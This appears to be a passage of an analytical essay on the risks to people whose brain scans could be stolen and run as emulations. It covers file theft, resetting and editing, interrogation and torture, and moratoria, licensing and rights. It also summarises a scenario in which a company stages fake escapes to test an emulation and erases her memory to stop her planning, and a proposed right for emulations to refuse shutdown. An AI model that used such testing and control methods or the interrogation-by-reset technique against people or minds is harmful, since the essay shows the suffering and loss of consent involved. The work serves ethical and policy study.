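US health-privacy rules protect medical records for 50 years after death, but they bind only healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and a preservation company may be none of these. Laws against computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets would cover an employee who copied the woman's file, but they would treat the company as the victim. The company might commit no offence if it ran her itself or sold her file to somebody who did.

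"Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. The man scanned, Miguel Acevedo, at first approves each copy himself. Later, people share the file without his permission, and when he tries to stop them, American courts rule that he has no right to control how others use it. After his death, laboratories and businesses continue to run copies of him on a vast scale. The title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén that engineers used for decades as a standard test image.

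The story's ruling is fictional, but it resembles a real one. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), doctors had developed a valuable cell line from a patient's spleen without telling him of their commercial interest. California's Supreme Court held that he could sue over the lack of informed consent, but that he did not own the cells once they had left his body. Nobody knows whether a court would extend that reasoning to a brain scan. A judge could distinguish the two on the ground that a scan, unlike a cell line, might be able to object once it is running.

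### Stealing the file

Suppose the woman's scan file is 4 petabytes, or 4,000 terabytes. It would fill about 133 drives of 30 terabytes each. The drives would weigh around 90 kilograms in total and take up about 50 litres, so they would fit in the boot of a car.

A thief could also send the file over a network. At 10 gigabits a second, transferring four petabytes (3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits) would take about 37 days, and a company that watched its outgoing traffic ought to notice. A less conspicuous transfer at 1 gigabit a second would take just over a year, but the thief may not mind waiting, since they couldn't run the file for decades anyway. An employee with physical access could copy the file to hard drives faster. A large drive writes roughly 250 megabytes a second and takes about 33 hours to fill, so someone who filled ten at a time would finish in under three weeks.

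Compressed to one byte per synapse, the file would fit on six drives and cross the same 10-gigabit connection in 38 hours. A good defence is to encrypt the file and keep the key somewhere else, perhaps split between several people. The 133 drives would then be useless without it. But whoever runs her must normally decrypt the file first, and an insider can copy it then.

A thief could steal a scan long before having a computer that can run it. On the estimates in the hardware section, a home computer able to run an uncompressed emulation is at least 25 years away. Until then, the thief would have to copy the data to new drives every few years, but between copies the drives could sit in a cupboard, using no electricity and leaving nothing for an inspector to detect. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, so the time limit for the theft could expire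 long before anyone ran the file.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that computer security is central to whether emulation would be safe. Their main concern was geopolitical. They concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise the world if attackers can easily steal that time. Publishing the methods and software, they argued, would likewise make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively expected that security was achievable and favoured open development.

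Stolen computing time matters to the woman as well, since a criminal who could hijack 20,000 chips would not have to buy them. But secure computers would protect her less than they would protect the world's governments, because the man in the spare room owns his machine, and good security would help him keep other people out of it. Open software would help him too, because he would already have the program and need only the scan. A policy of openness would therefore have to let researchers publish their methods but not the scans of particular people.

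Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. For a few years, only large organisations could run an emulation. But people would also have more years to steal the scans before home machines could run them, so starting early may be worse for the first people scanned even if it is safer for the world.

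### Who would want to run her

Hanson expects employers to run the scans and to keep copying workers for as long as the extra labour pays for the hardware. In *The Age of Em*, employers can choose whom to copy, so most workers are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Many copies are made for one short task and then end or retire. If Hanson is right, employers would probably never want to copy an ordinary customer of a preservation company.

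The main objection to this scenario is the price. A full emulation costs $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much as a senior professional who charges $200. Even if it ran at five times human speed, its work would cost 40 times as much as the professional's. A leading AI model needs only 8 to 16 chips, so the same 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies at once. An AI system can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that spent several hours on it would cost more than $100,000. AI that can do most of this work will also probably exist before emulations do, since building an emulation may depend on it.

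This objection is convincing for full emulations and less so for compressed ones. If a compact model of a person needed as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 15 chips could run it for $30 an hour. A copied expert would then cost less than a living one, and the same chips could run only one or two copies of the AI model. The objection would then depend on the AI being better at the job. It probably would be, since engineers can build it for that job, whereas the model of a person also has to reproduce her eyesight, balance and appetite. Hanson's economy would need compression to work very well and AI progress to stall, and the second looks unlikely.

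If employers drop out, there should be far fewer instances. The remaining hosts would want a human mind for its own sake, or a particular person, so cheaper AI would not deter them.

Researchers could run a scan to test a drug on a modelled brain or to study how memories form. They would seldom care whose brain it was, and would choose the scan with the fewest restrictions and the most published results. Because each laboratory would choose the same way, one person's scan could become the standard, as Acevedo's does in the story.

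The woman herself paid because she wanted to live. Nectome plans to set aside 100 times the yearly cost of storing each client, but keeping an emulation running could require far more money. If it cost $350 million a year and investments returned 4 percent after inflation, it would take a fund of almost $9 billion. At $30 an hour, the fund would need about $6.6 million, which is still more than most people leave. Many customers might therefore survive only as stored files, or run for a few weeks whenever the money allowed. Her husband might pay for some of that time because he misses her. A stranger obsessed with her might pay as well, and a company selling companionship would have a reason to serve both.

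A state might run a scan to learn what the person knew. Scanning destroys the brain, so this is a poor way to question a living prisoner, but a state could use it to question a dead official, a defector or a murdered witness whose brain someone had preserved. An interrogator could try one approach, then restart the instance from the file and try another, and the instance would not remember the first attempt. A week of this at full cost comes to $6.7 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. The agency might not need to steal the file, because a court could order the company to provide it.

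Of the people who might run an emulation, those who want to hurt someone are the least likely to be satisfied with cheap AI instead, if they want a victim who really suffers. They don't need the emulation to be productive, to run at full speed, or even to match the person whose scan they bought. At first, the price of running one would exclude nearly all of them. Someone keeping a scan at home would have to wait for that price to fall, but storing the scan in the meantime would cost only a few replacement drives.

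## What the owner of the machine could do to an emulated person

Once the man in the spare room has the woman's scan file and a machine that can run it, most of what he can do to her takes little skill. Her memories, her body and the room she seems to be in are all data on his computer.

| Power | What the host does | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the senses | supplies every signal that reaches her sensory neurons | pain without injury, false surroundings, or no sensation at all |
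| Pausing | stops the run | keeping her for years without her noticing |
| Resetting | loads an earlier saved state | undoing anything she has learned, including what he did to her |
| Copying | starts another instance from the same file | many workers or victims from one theft |
| Editing | changes stored values for neurons and synapses | sharpening a feeling, damaging a memory, perhaps altering a loyalty |
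| Changing speed | gives the run more chips or fewer | a long ordeal in a short time, or a world that rushes past her |
| Deletion | erases the instance | ending her life, threatening to, or removing a witness |

Pausing, copying, resetting and deleting an emulated person are ordinary file operations, and anyone who can back up a laptop could learn them. To control her senses, the owner would need a virtual body for her, which he would probably download. Editing her brain is the hardest. He might make pain worse by strengthening every synapse along the pathways that carry it, but to remove one conversation from her memory and leave the rest alone, he would have to know where her brain stores it.

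Pain normally starts with damage to the body, but the host can skip the damage and directly activate the neurons that signal a burn, much as Eon's program activated its fly's taste neurons. Someone torturing a living person must keep them alive to continue, but the woman's virtual body need not bleed, and if she faints or goes numb, the host can load her emulated brain's state from an hour before.

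### Why resetting matters so much

During an interrogation, a living prisoner learns which questions come up again and which promises turn out to be false. An emulated prisoner loses that knowledge each time she is reset to an earlier state, while the interrogator keeps what he has learned.

Suppose the host wants the woman to tell him a secret, which takes a six-step conversation. At each step he can think of ten things to say, and only one works. If he has to start from the beginning after every mistake and can't tell where he went wrong, he might need a million conversations. If he can tell when a step has gone well, he can save her state at that point and return to it after each failure. He then needs at most ten attempts per step, or sixty in all. The final instance remembers only one conversation, in which a stranger said the right thing at every step.

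People's answers are messier than this, and he might misjudge when a step had gone well. But most people can tell whether someone is starting to trust them. The sixty attempts, at a minute each, take an hour and cost about $40,000 at the full price of running her.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that uses a similar method to make an emulation safe. The emulation, Emma, starts as a composite of thousands of volunteers' brain scans. The company stages escapes so that she thinks she has reached the real world and has a chance to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory to keep her from forming a plan. The company finds that she does office work most productively when she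 believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad don't offer Emma as a forecast, but nothing in the method is far-fetched once an emulation exists.

Her case also shows how resetting can make up for ignorance. The company can change something, see what she does, and reset her if the change made matters worse, so it doesn't need a theory of how brains store loyalty. The man in the spare room could do the same, though less skillfully.

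Resetting also erases the woman's memory of any earlier abuse. If the police found the owner's machine and talked to her, she could tell them only about the time since her last reset, and she might sincerely describe him as kind. She would have no scars, and her calendar would show whatever date he had chosen. Any remaining evidence would be on his own drives, in logs that he could have switched off.

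### Kinds of wrong

Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for serious wrongs against conscious beings inside a computation. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes the case he had in mind, in which a superintelligent AI creates conscious simulations of people to study and then destroys them. A private host could commit mind crime for pettier reasons, and those reasons affect both what happens to the emulated person and what might make him stop.

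An owner who is cruel for the sake of cruelty wants the emulated person to suffer. Sandberg, quoted by Live Science, wrote that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse" is present in pinching an emulated mouse's tail. On that view, the owner's conduct is ugly if he believes the emulated person can feel it, though she is a victim only if he is right.

An operator could profit from forcing an emulated person to work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how to do this with saved states. The operator picks a state saved when the worker was at her most productive and starts a copy from it whenever a short job comes in. After the job, the operator deletes the copy to make room for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour, because people otherwise tire, get bored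 and sleep.

Shulman writes about emulations who accept deletion for the good of their group. The man doesn't need her to accept deletion, as long as she doesn't know what happens at the end of the hour. Cheap AI may destroy the market for her work, but if it doesn't, competition would favour hosts who treat their workers this way. Competition might also favour making them miserable. Sotala and Gloor report Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds could turn out to be more productive than happy ones.

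An interrogator may be able to get information from an emulated person without hurting her, for instance by impersonating her husband. He could also check her answers by questioning several copies of her separately. People in pain say whatever they think will make it stop, but the copies would tend to invent different lies and agree on the truth. The check could still fail, because the copies would share any false memories and any cover story she prepared before the scan. Even so, it could make torture a more reliable source of information than it is with a single living prisoner, which would weaken a common practical argument against torture.

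Deception can be wrong even when it is pleasant. The woman might believe that she recovered in hospital and went home, where a chatbot plays her husband. She might be happier than if she knew the truth. But she would be giving her affection to the chatbot and planning a future she can't have, and the host would have decided for her that she was better off not knowing.

Careless experiments could do as much damage as cruelty. Shulman describes putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, and altering the software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. He expects most such alterations to leave the copies "cognitively impaired or mentally ill". A university would have to justify this to an ethics board, but a hobbyist could change a setting just to see what it did. An altered mind might also suffer in ways the hobbyist wouldn't recognise. Bradley and Saad call these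 "alien harms", which humans can't undergo or even imagine.

The man could neglect her without planning to. He might start her, lose interest and go away for a fortnight, leaving her alone in an empty room. At five times human speed, she would experience this as 70 days. Operators often set servers to restart a crashed program, so she might wake in the same room after every power cut. Gizmodo suggests that even a furnished virtual world might be too boring for an emulation, and that its keepers would then have to improve it.

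### Can a contented victim consent?

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company must justify: creating Emma, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and giving her no political voice. A human prisoner could also suffer most of these. Deception, brainwashing and exploitation change most when the victim is an emulation, because a host can use deception and brainwashing to hide the exploitation.

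The company deceives Emma because it needs to know how she will behave when she thinks nobody can stop her. Her whole world has to be false, because she could otherwise come to suspect a test. The company also brainwashes her by deleting beliefs it dislikes, such as the belief that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, and by linking unwanted thoughts to fear until she stops having them. Afterward, she may say that she is delighted to do people's tax returns for free. Bradley and Saad argue that her enthusiasm doesn't make the arrangement fair, because the company produced it.

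If the woman told an inspector that she was happy, that would prove little, because the man could have edited her or reset her until she said it. A complaint would be better evidence, because few hosts would edit an emulation to make it accuse them.

Bradley and Saad consider whether a host could make up for Emma's suffering by giving her large amounts of pleasure. They object that a person who punches a colleague can't cancel the wrong by pointing to earlier favours. They also argue that compensation can't pass from one life to another, so a wonderful year for one instance doesn't compensate another that was terrified when the host deleted it the day before.

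### Power and the people who hold it

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that how much of the problem is the power itself, and how much is what people would do with it, depends mainly on institutions. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. Vulnerability comes in degrees. A worker who could find ten other jobs is less vulnerable to her boss than one who could find none. The emulated woman depends on one man for everything she sees and for each further second of her life.

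Chomanski uses a story about a genie to test whether it is wrong to create someone so vulnerable. The genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. In return, the child will always carry a hidden device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks accepting the offer would be permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, and clearly wrong in a world of sadists. Balthasar has the same power in both worlds, so the difference must lie in how people can be expected to use it.

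Real people fall somewhere in between, so Chomanski looks for institutions that would give selfish people a reason to protect emulations. Officials are also imperfect, and he cites research that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He places more hope in competition. Emulations with wages could hire protection companies and leave those that served them badly, or they could choose which state to be citizens of and pay taxes to.

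This might work for an employed emulation who knows her situation. Chomanski concedes that it would probably fail for emulated animals, because they can't sign contracts or easily communicate their choices. It would probably fail for the woman in the spare room too, because she has no income and can't contact anybody. She might have hired a company before she died, which Chomanski suggests people could do if emulation preserves identity, but the company would need a reason to look for a stolen copy.

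He also doubts that anyone could easily keep emulations secret, because creating them would take substantial resources and staff. That is a good argument about creating the first emulation, but it is much less persuasive about a man who only has to start a copied file. For animals, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on a victim's behalf and keep part of the damages. This would suit the woman better than a protection contract, because it would give strangers a reason to search for victims who can't call for help.

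The genie story may also make power seem less harmful than it is. Chomanski discusses the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the other is kind. He accepts that such lifelong vulnerability would be bad for an adult, other things being equal. The emulated person would therefore be in a bad position even with a gentle and attentive host, and she would have good reason to want to leave his machine.

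### How much suffering one machine could hold

The total time lived on a machine is

subjective years = instances × speed × running time in years

Someone who runs 20 instances at three times human speed for 30 days produces 1,800 days of experience, or nearly five years. Adding instances or speed takes more computing power, so the host's hardware limits both. If the man's server can run only one emulation at human speed, he can torment one person for one subjective year each year. After ten doublings in computing power per dollar, which would take 20 to 40 years at the rates considered earlier, a server at the same price could run about a thousand emulations at that speed.

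Thought experiments can involve far more simulated time than anyone could pay for. At one stage of her testing, Emma lives through about 10 million subjective years in just under two years. At the present estimate of $350 million per subjective year for a full emulation, that would cost $3.5 quadrillion, roughly thirty times annual world economic output. Suffering on that scale would require either much cheaper hardware or very good compression.

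Someone who secretly abuses a person or an animal has to keep the victim fed and quiet and usually has to be present, so his waking hours limit how much deliberate cruelty he can inflict. The host of an emulated person doesn't face these limits. He can write a short program that torments a thousand instances while he is at work. Factory farms also cause suffering on a huge scale without anybody's constant attention, but their owners need land, feed and buyers for the meat.

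Sotala and Gloor use *suffering risk*, or s-risk, for the possibility of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes intentional harm, suffering that is a side effect of large projects, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. The suffering of emulations in one spare room would be nowhere near the scale of an s-risk. The larger worry is a future with so many minds that the suffering of a tiny fraction would reach that scale. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them were in torment, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

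Some of that cruelty might have public approval. Sotala and Gloor point to the Roman games and the widespread wish today to see criminals suffer, and they imagine societies that keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) is about a war over whether civilisations may keep running virtual hells.

### How much abuse to expect

Robin Hanson responds to these fears by arguing that torture usually isn't profitable. In the economy he describes, nearly all emulations exist because somebody profits from their work, so tortured ones would be a small share of the total even if some rich people were cruel. He adds that anyone troubled by the absolute amount of torture should object to any future in which civilisation grows, and should want to end civilisation.

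The second point needs more argument. A person can object to the number of murders in a growing city without wanting to abolish the city. Whether the share or the total matters more also depends on the moral theory. As Sotala and Gloor explain, a classical utilitarian might accept some terrible lives in exchange for many more happy ones, while people who think that nothing can make up for torture would not. The happiness of other emulations, even copies of the victim, does not relieve her suffering.

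The first point depends on an enormous population of emulated workers, which may never exist if AI is cheaper. The emulations held by cruel hosts could then be a much larger share of a much smaller population, and Hanson's argument would not be very reassuring.

Even if only a small share of owners abuse emulations, the number of victims can also become large as hardware improves. If 100 million households each owned a machine that could run one emulation, and one household in a million used it to torture an emulation made from a stolen scan around the clock, there would be 100 victims at any moment. After the machines' capacity doubled ten more times, the same 100 households could torture more than 100,000 emulations at once.

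One participant in the 2011 forum thread on the torture of emulated people doubted that easy access to victims would tempt many people who are not cruel now. He agreed that emulation would make torture easier, as the internet had made pornography easier to get, but he expected only a modest increase. Others replied that people already abuse partners, children and animals who they know can suffer, and that much of this abuse goes unreported.

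Hidden abuse is common. The World Health Organization estimates that about a quarter of women who have had a partner have suffered physical or sexual violence from one. But much of this violence grows out of jealousy and the wish to control someone the abuser lives with, so it is weak evidence of how a stranger would treat the woman's file. It is good evidence of the danger if a violent husband or a stalker obtained it.

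Cruelty to animals is a closer comparison, because the victim can't report it and may mean nothing to the abuser. In a survey of about 43,000 American adults in 2001 and 2002, 1.8 percent said they had ever been cruel to an animal on purpose. People hide such things, so the true figure is probably higher. But it also includes people who kicked a dog once as a child, and very few of the people included would buy a stolen brain scan and pay to run it. The rate of cruelty to emulations would therefore start far below 1.8 percent, but even a thousandth of that rate, across 100 million households, would mean 1,800 abusive hosts.

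A host could switch off an emulated person's face and voice, which might make some people more willing to hurt her. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger, but used a virtual woman who the participants knew wasn't real. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks, as did all 11 who communicated with her only by text. The participants were following instructions and had good reason to think they were harming nobody, so the result doesn't measure cruelty, but it suggests that seeing and hearing the woman held a few people back.

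The trade in images of child sexual abuse may be the best available evidence of what happens when technology makes a hidden crime easier. Reports to the American clearing house for such material rose from about 3,000 in 1998 to more than 18 million in 2018. Much of the increase came from automatic scanning and repeated reports of the same files, so offending can't have risen nearly as much. Still, easy copying and easy contact between offenders clearly enlarged the trade. People who traded emulations could also copy files and find each other easily. Each file they passed on could produce new victims, whereas copying an image extends the harm already done to a real child.

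Some people fear that, given enough time, a copy of nearly everyone will fall into a sadist's hands. If each person's risk stays at one in 10,000 a year, the chance reaches about 10 percent after 1,000 years and 63 percent after 10,000. If better protection halves the yearly risk every century, the total never passes 2 percent. The fear is therefore justified only if protection stops improving, which nobody can yet predict.

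Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful argument from West (2017), who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". He argues that people keep animals in terrible conditions because it makes meat cheap, and would stop if meat grown from cells were cheaper. On this view, the demand for forced labour should disappear if AI works better than emulations. But West concedes that the pursuit of efficiency could still cause great suffering, for example in games full of conscious characters that exist for players to kill.

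Laziness also doesn't protect the woman from neglect or careless experiments. Probably few people would enjoy hurting her, and most of them would never get her file. More might start her out of curiosity, find her distress unpleasant and mute the sound, but her distress would continue unless they also stopped the run.

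## Controls on scanning, copying and research

A facility able to scan a human brain would need thousands of microscopes, a large staff and a lot of money, so an inspector could find it. Control is easiest before the scan, because afterwards somebody has to guard every copy of the resulting file.

It is also easier to write rules before anyone profits from breaking them. Bradley and Saad point out that useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody has an incentive yet to discount their interests. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he writes that the group cut artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought that discussing longer-term risks would spoil their marketing.

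### A moratorium

Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines could add a vast amount, perhaps irreversibly, because they might come to outnumber humans.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or an account of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains, so nobody can calculate the risk.
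4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size, so the research should stop while people learn enough to assess it.

New evidence could end the ban early or extend it. Other supporters add that a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow the work, because a government can lift a ban quickly but would struggle to close an industry that already owned millions of conscious programs. A ban may also be popular. In a Sentience Institute survey, 69 percent of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI.

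Metzinger gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. People who weigh the two equally would regret the happy lives that a ban prevented, but a 24-year delay would forgo little happiness if emulated people might then live for centuries, so the disagreement matters mainly for a permanent ban. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects instead that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. This objection is weaker against worries about a human emulation than against worries about ordinary AI, because the emulation's builders set out to copy a system known to suffer.

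Metzinger lists four things a system needs to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states it wants to end, and be unable to experience those states as anything but real and its own. Engineers might design an AI that lacked one of the four and so could be conscious without suffering. They couldn't remove one from an emulation of the woman in the example without turning her into somebody very different, because her living brain met all four conditions.

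The proposed ban on creating consciousness might not cover scanning a dead brain, because the scan produces only a file, which feels nothing. Companies could scan customers throughout the 2030s and 2040s and have the files ready when the ban ended. The ban would also end before private users could run uncompressed emulations on home machines, which on the earlier estimate is at least 25 years away, in 2051 or later. A moratorium meant to protect people from misuse by private users would have to cover the scanning of whole human brains and last until somebody could show that the files were safe.

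A ban would sacrifice some medical knowledge. Live Science reports that some people hope emulated laboratory animals will replace real ones, and a good model of a human brain might show how a drug acts before any patient takes it. Researchers could still map wiring and model single circuits, which is most of what they do now. The loss would also be limited because a model accurate enough to stand in for a patient might suffer as a patient would, so an ethics committee would have to refuse many of the experiments even without a ban.

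A ban on scanning would also harm people who hope to survive through emulation. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving people, discusses emulation as a possible form of revival. A ban could leave preservation legal, and a well-preserved brain can be scanned later as long as somebody keeps storing it. If one storage company in 200 failed each year, about 11 percent of today's clients would lose their chance of revival by 2050. Supporters of a ban are asking those people to accept that risk to protect instances that don't yet exist.

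If only careful researchers obeyed a ban, the first human emulation might be made by the least careful. A ban could also encourage silence, because a laboratory that suspected its model was conscious would have to admit to a crime to get help. An exemption for laboratories that pause the model, save its state and report it would reduce that problem. Scanning is harder to hide than most AI research, since a rogue company can rent chips quietly but can't easily conceal a factory full of microscopes. A government could build such a factory in secret, though, and other countries would need a treaty with inspections to detect it.

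A ban would also prevent researchers from gathering some of the evidence that might justify lifting it. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone would not resolve whether software can suffer. "We have to build these systems," he said, and ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answers would not settle the question, as discussed earlier, but researchers could learn other things from a running emulation, such as which changes stop it from reporting pain.

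*Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) describes the same dilemma for organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. To learn which organoids can suffer, researchers would have to create some that do. If they don't find out, they may go on hurting organoids by accident. Metzinger concedes that the research he wants could itself produce the first artificial suffering, and that cruel people could use its findings.

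### Whether emulation research is harmful in itself

Some people would welcome a finished human emulation and still want the research to stop. They think an emulated person, able to think faster and improve herself, might help humanity survive the arrival of dangerous AI. Their objection is to what happens on the way there:

1. Researchers will emulate parts of the brain, or work out how those parts learn, long before they can emulate a whole person.
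2. AI companies will use any of these partial results that make their programs more capable.
3. More capable AI, arriving sooner, makes human extinction more likely.
4. The research will probably stall partway, so the world will get the harm without the benefit.

The first premise looks right, since the fly model is already a partial result of this kind. The fourth is plausible, because nobody has faithfully emulated the worm forty years after researchers published its wiring. The third depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, so anyone who thinks the danger is small can reject it.

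The second premise is the weakest. AI has advanced a lot with little help from neuroscience. Proponents of the argument accept this and reply that neuroscience hasn't yet found much that AI could use. At least one company, Flourish, is looking for the brain's core algorithm to build AI, so someone would try to use it if it were found. Timing is a bigger problem. If AI able to run emulation research exists before the first human emulation, as seems likely, many of the partial results will arrive too late to speed up AI by much.

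Proponents also doubt that a project could avoid the danger by keeping its results secret, because so large an effort would leak. They doubt that a team could easily copy a brain without understanding it, because the team would have to understand the parts well enough to test them. Using machine learning to fill gaps in that understanding might make things worse, because a program with learning rules that no human brain uses might be very capable but a poor copy of a person.

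This argument and the case for protecting emulated people lead to different controls, and a ban written for one purpose could do almost nothing for the other. If the danger is faster AI, the riskiest research is on how synapses learn, and wiring maps may be harmless or even useful. But a detailed map of one person's brain is the riskiest product if the concern is the theft of someone's emulated mind, while research on how mouse synapses learn doesn't threaten any particular person.

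### Licensing the scanners

A licence would allow some scanning under conditions. It could require the facility to check that each person had consented in writing, log every brain it received, encrypt the finished file, and destroy the images and any working copies after delivery. A company that had spent billions of dollars on microscopes would have a strong reason to avoid losing its licence.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 already requires most organisations that store dead people's tissue for research to hold a licence. The Act covers material containing human cells, so it applies to a preserved brain but not to a scan of one. It also makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to hold human tissue intending to analyse its DNA without consent. A legislature could create a similar offence for mapping the structure of somebody's brain without consent.

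Licensing would stop companies from scanning people in secret or without their consent, at least in countries that enforced it. It would not stop an employee of a licensed facility from copying a person's scan file, or a customer from choosing a facility abroad. Files made before the law took effect would still be as useful to a thief as newer ones.

### Research ethics for animals and people

Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, then move on to vertebrates such as mice. This order gives ethics committees time to practise on simpler minds. Researchers also need to experiment on living animals to make the emulations accurate, and Sandberg does not want progress to depend on killing large numbers of them.

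He bases his advice to researchers on the assumption that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original had. He says they should give animal emulations virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems, and make sure their lives are otherwise good. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* attributes the suggestions about painkillers and quality of life to a talk he gave in 2013. He thinks researchers would have a duty to look after brain-damaged human emulations from flawed early scans, and might not be allowed to switch them off. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of his paper, he wants computational modellers themselves to guard against software suffering as the field progresses.

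An ethics committee could make this advice binding. It could require a team to show that a smaller model wouldn't answer the question, set limits on distress, and require an automatic pause if the model exceeded them. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that where denying an organoid's consciousness might harm it, researchers should assume it is conscious, without waiting for proof, and then ask what kinds of experience it could have. A committee reviewing a mouse emulation could likewise skip the argument about consciousness and ask whether the model contained pain pathways or could remember being afraid.

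Human emulation would be much harder to approve. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Metzinger imagines a scientist asking for money to engineer infants with mental disabilities to study their development. Any committee would refuse. He thinks the first conscious machines could be in a similar position, aware of their own defects and with nobody on the committee to represent them. The scanned person's consent helps only a little, because she can't know what a faulty version of herself will go through.

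Sandberg raises the case of an emulation that volunteers for a painful or lethal experiment, expecting a backup to replace it. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, though he notes that views about acceptable suffering have changed before. I think a committee should still refuse the experiment, because the instance in pain can't be sure it will still agree halfway through, and the backup gets the benefit without the pain.

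Research ethics committees also have limited reach. The main American rules on research with people define a human subject as a living individual, so they probably would not cover an emulation of a dead person. The rules apply mostly to federally funded research. A privately funded start-up might never need a committee's approval, and a hobbyist would not seek it.

### A trustee for each scan file

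A dead person can't check what a company does with the file of their brain scan, but a trustee could. The trustee would hold the person's written instructions, inspect the company's logs and refuse any run that broke the instructions. If the company went bankrupt, the trustee could move the file to another holder or have it destroyed.

Encryption could give the trustee real power. A company can split the key to her file into five parts so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. This method, called secret sharing, hides the key as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each person one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but any two are consistent with every possible key. If the company held two parts, and the trustee, the husband and a court held one each, the company could not start her on its own.

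The arrangement would stop a careless or greedy company, and a thief who took only the encrypted file. It would fail if somebody copied the file while it was decrypted for a lawful run. A trustee might also depend on the company for its fees, or give up after 80 years of looking after someone nobody alive remembers. Competition, which Chomanski favours for protection companies, would let the woman choose, before her death, a trustee that had refused a run in the past. But it could also produce cheap trustees who approved everything, so a regulator would still have to check them.

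Once an emulated adult is running and can understand her situation, she shouldn't need a trustee to decide for her, and she may disagree with the instructions she left. The trustee could then act more like her lawyer, taking her complaints to somebody outside the machine. If an instance is confused or damaged, the trustee would have to keep making decisions for her.

### Limits on copies and rights for every instance

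A simple rule would limit each person to one running instance and two or three encrypted backups. Employers couldn't fill a data centre with copies of one worker, and courts would avoid some strange cases. Sandberg asks in the Live Science article whether a contract binds both copies, whether each is guilty of what the original did, and how to stop somebody from winning an election by copying voters.

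But a host can still commit serious abuse while running only one instance at a time, for example by stopping and restarting the woman 59 times, until she happens to consent to something. The limit would therefore have to count starts as well as running instances, and each start would have to be recorded somewhere the host can't alter, though that record would not include stolen copies.

A Gizmodo writer proposed a list of rights for human emulations in 2010. An emulation could refuse to let anyone shut it down, experiment on it or change its code. It could also read its own code, keep its thoughts private, determine its own life, and choose whether to copy itself. If each instance had these rights, a host couldn't use one copy's consent to justify what he did to another. The right to read its own code might also let an emulation discover secret resets, if that right covered the log of when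 the host had restarted it.

Some of the rights conflict. If an instance may copy itself and nobody may shut a copy down, each decision to copy could commit somebody to spending another $350 million a year at present prices. It would be more realistic to let emulations copy themselves only if they can pay for the copy, and to guarantee every instance storage if the money runs out. All these rights depend on a host who obeys the law or an outsider who can force the host to obey it, and someone with a stolen file is unlikely to tell the emulation what her rights are.

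### How long control would last

A single leak permanently ends control over a person's file. If each of *k* holders has an independent chance *p* of leaking the file each year, the chance of at least one leak over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*kt*</sup>.

| Holders of the file | 25 years, 1% a year | 100 years, 1% a year | 100 years, 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 63% | 10% |
| 3 | 53% | 95% | 26% |
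| 10 | 92% | more than 99.9% | 63% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has run such an archive. But they suggest that even very good security may not protect a file for as long as its owner hopes to live. Having fewer holders helps, although a file kept in only one place is easier to lose in a fire.

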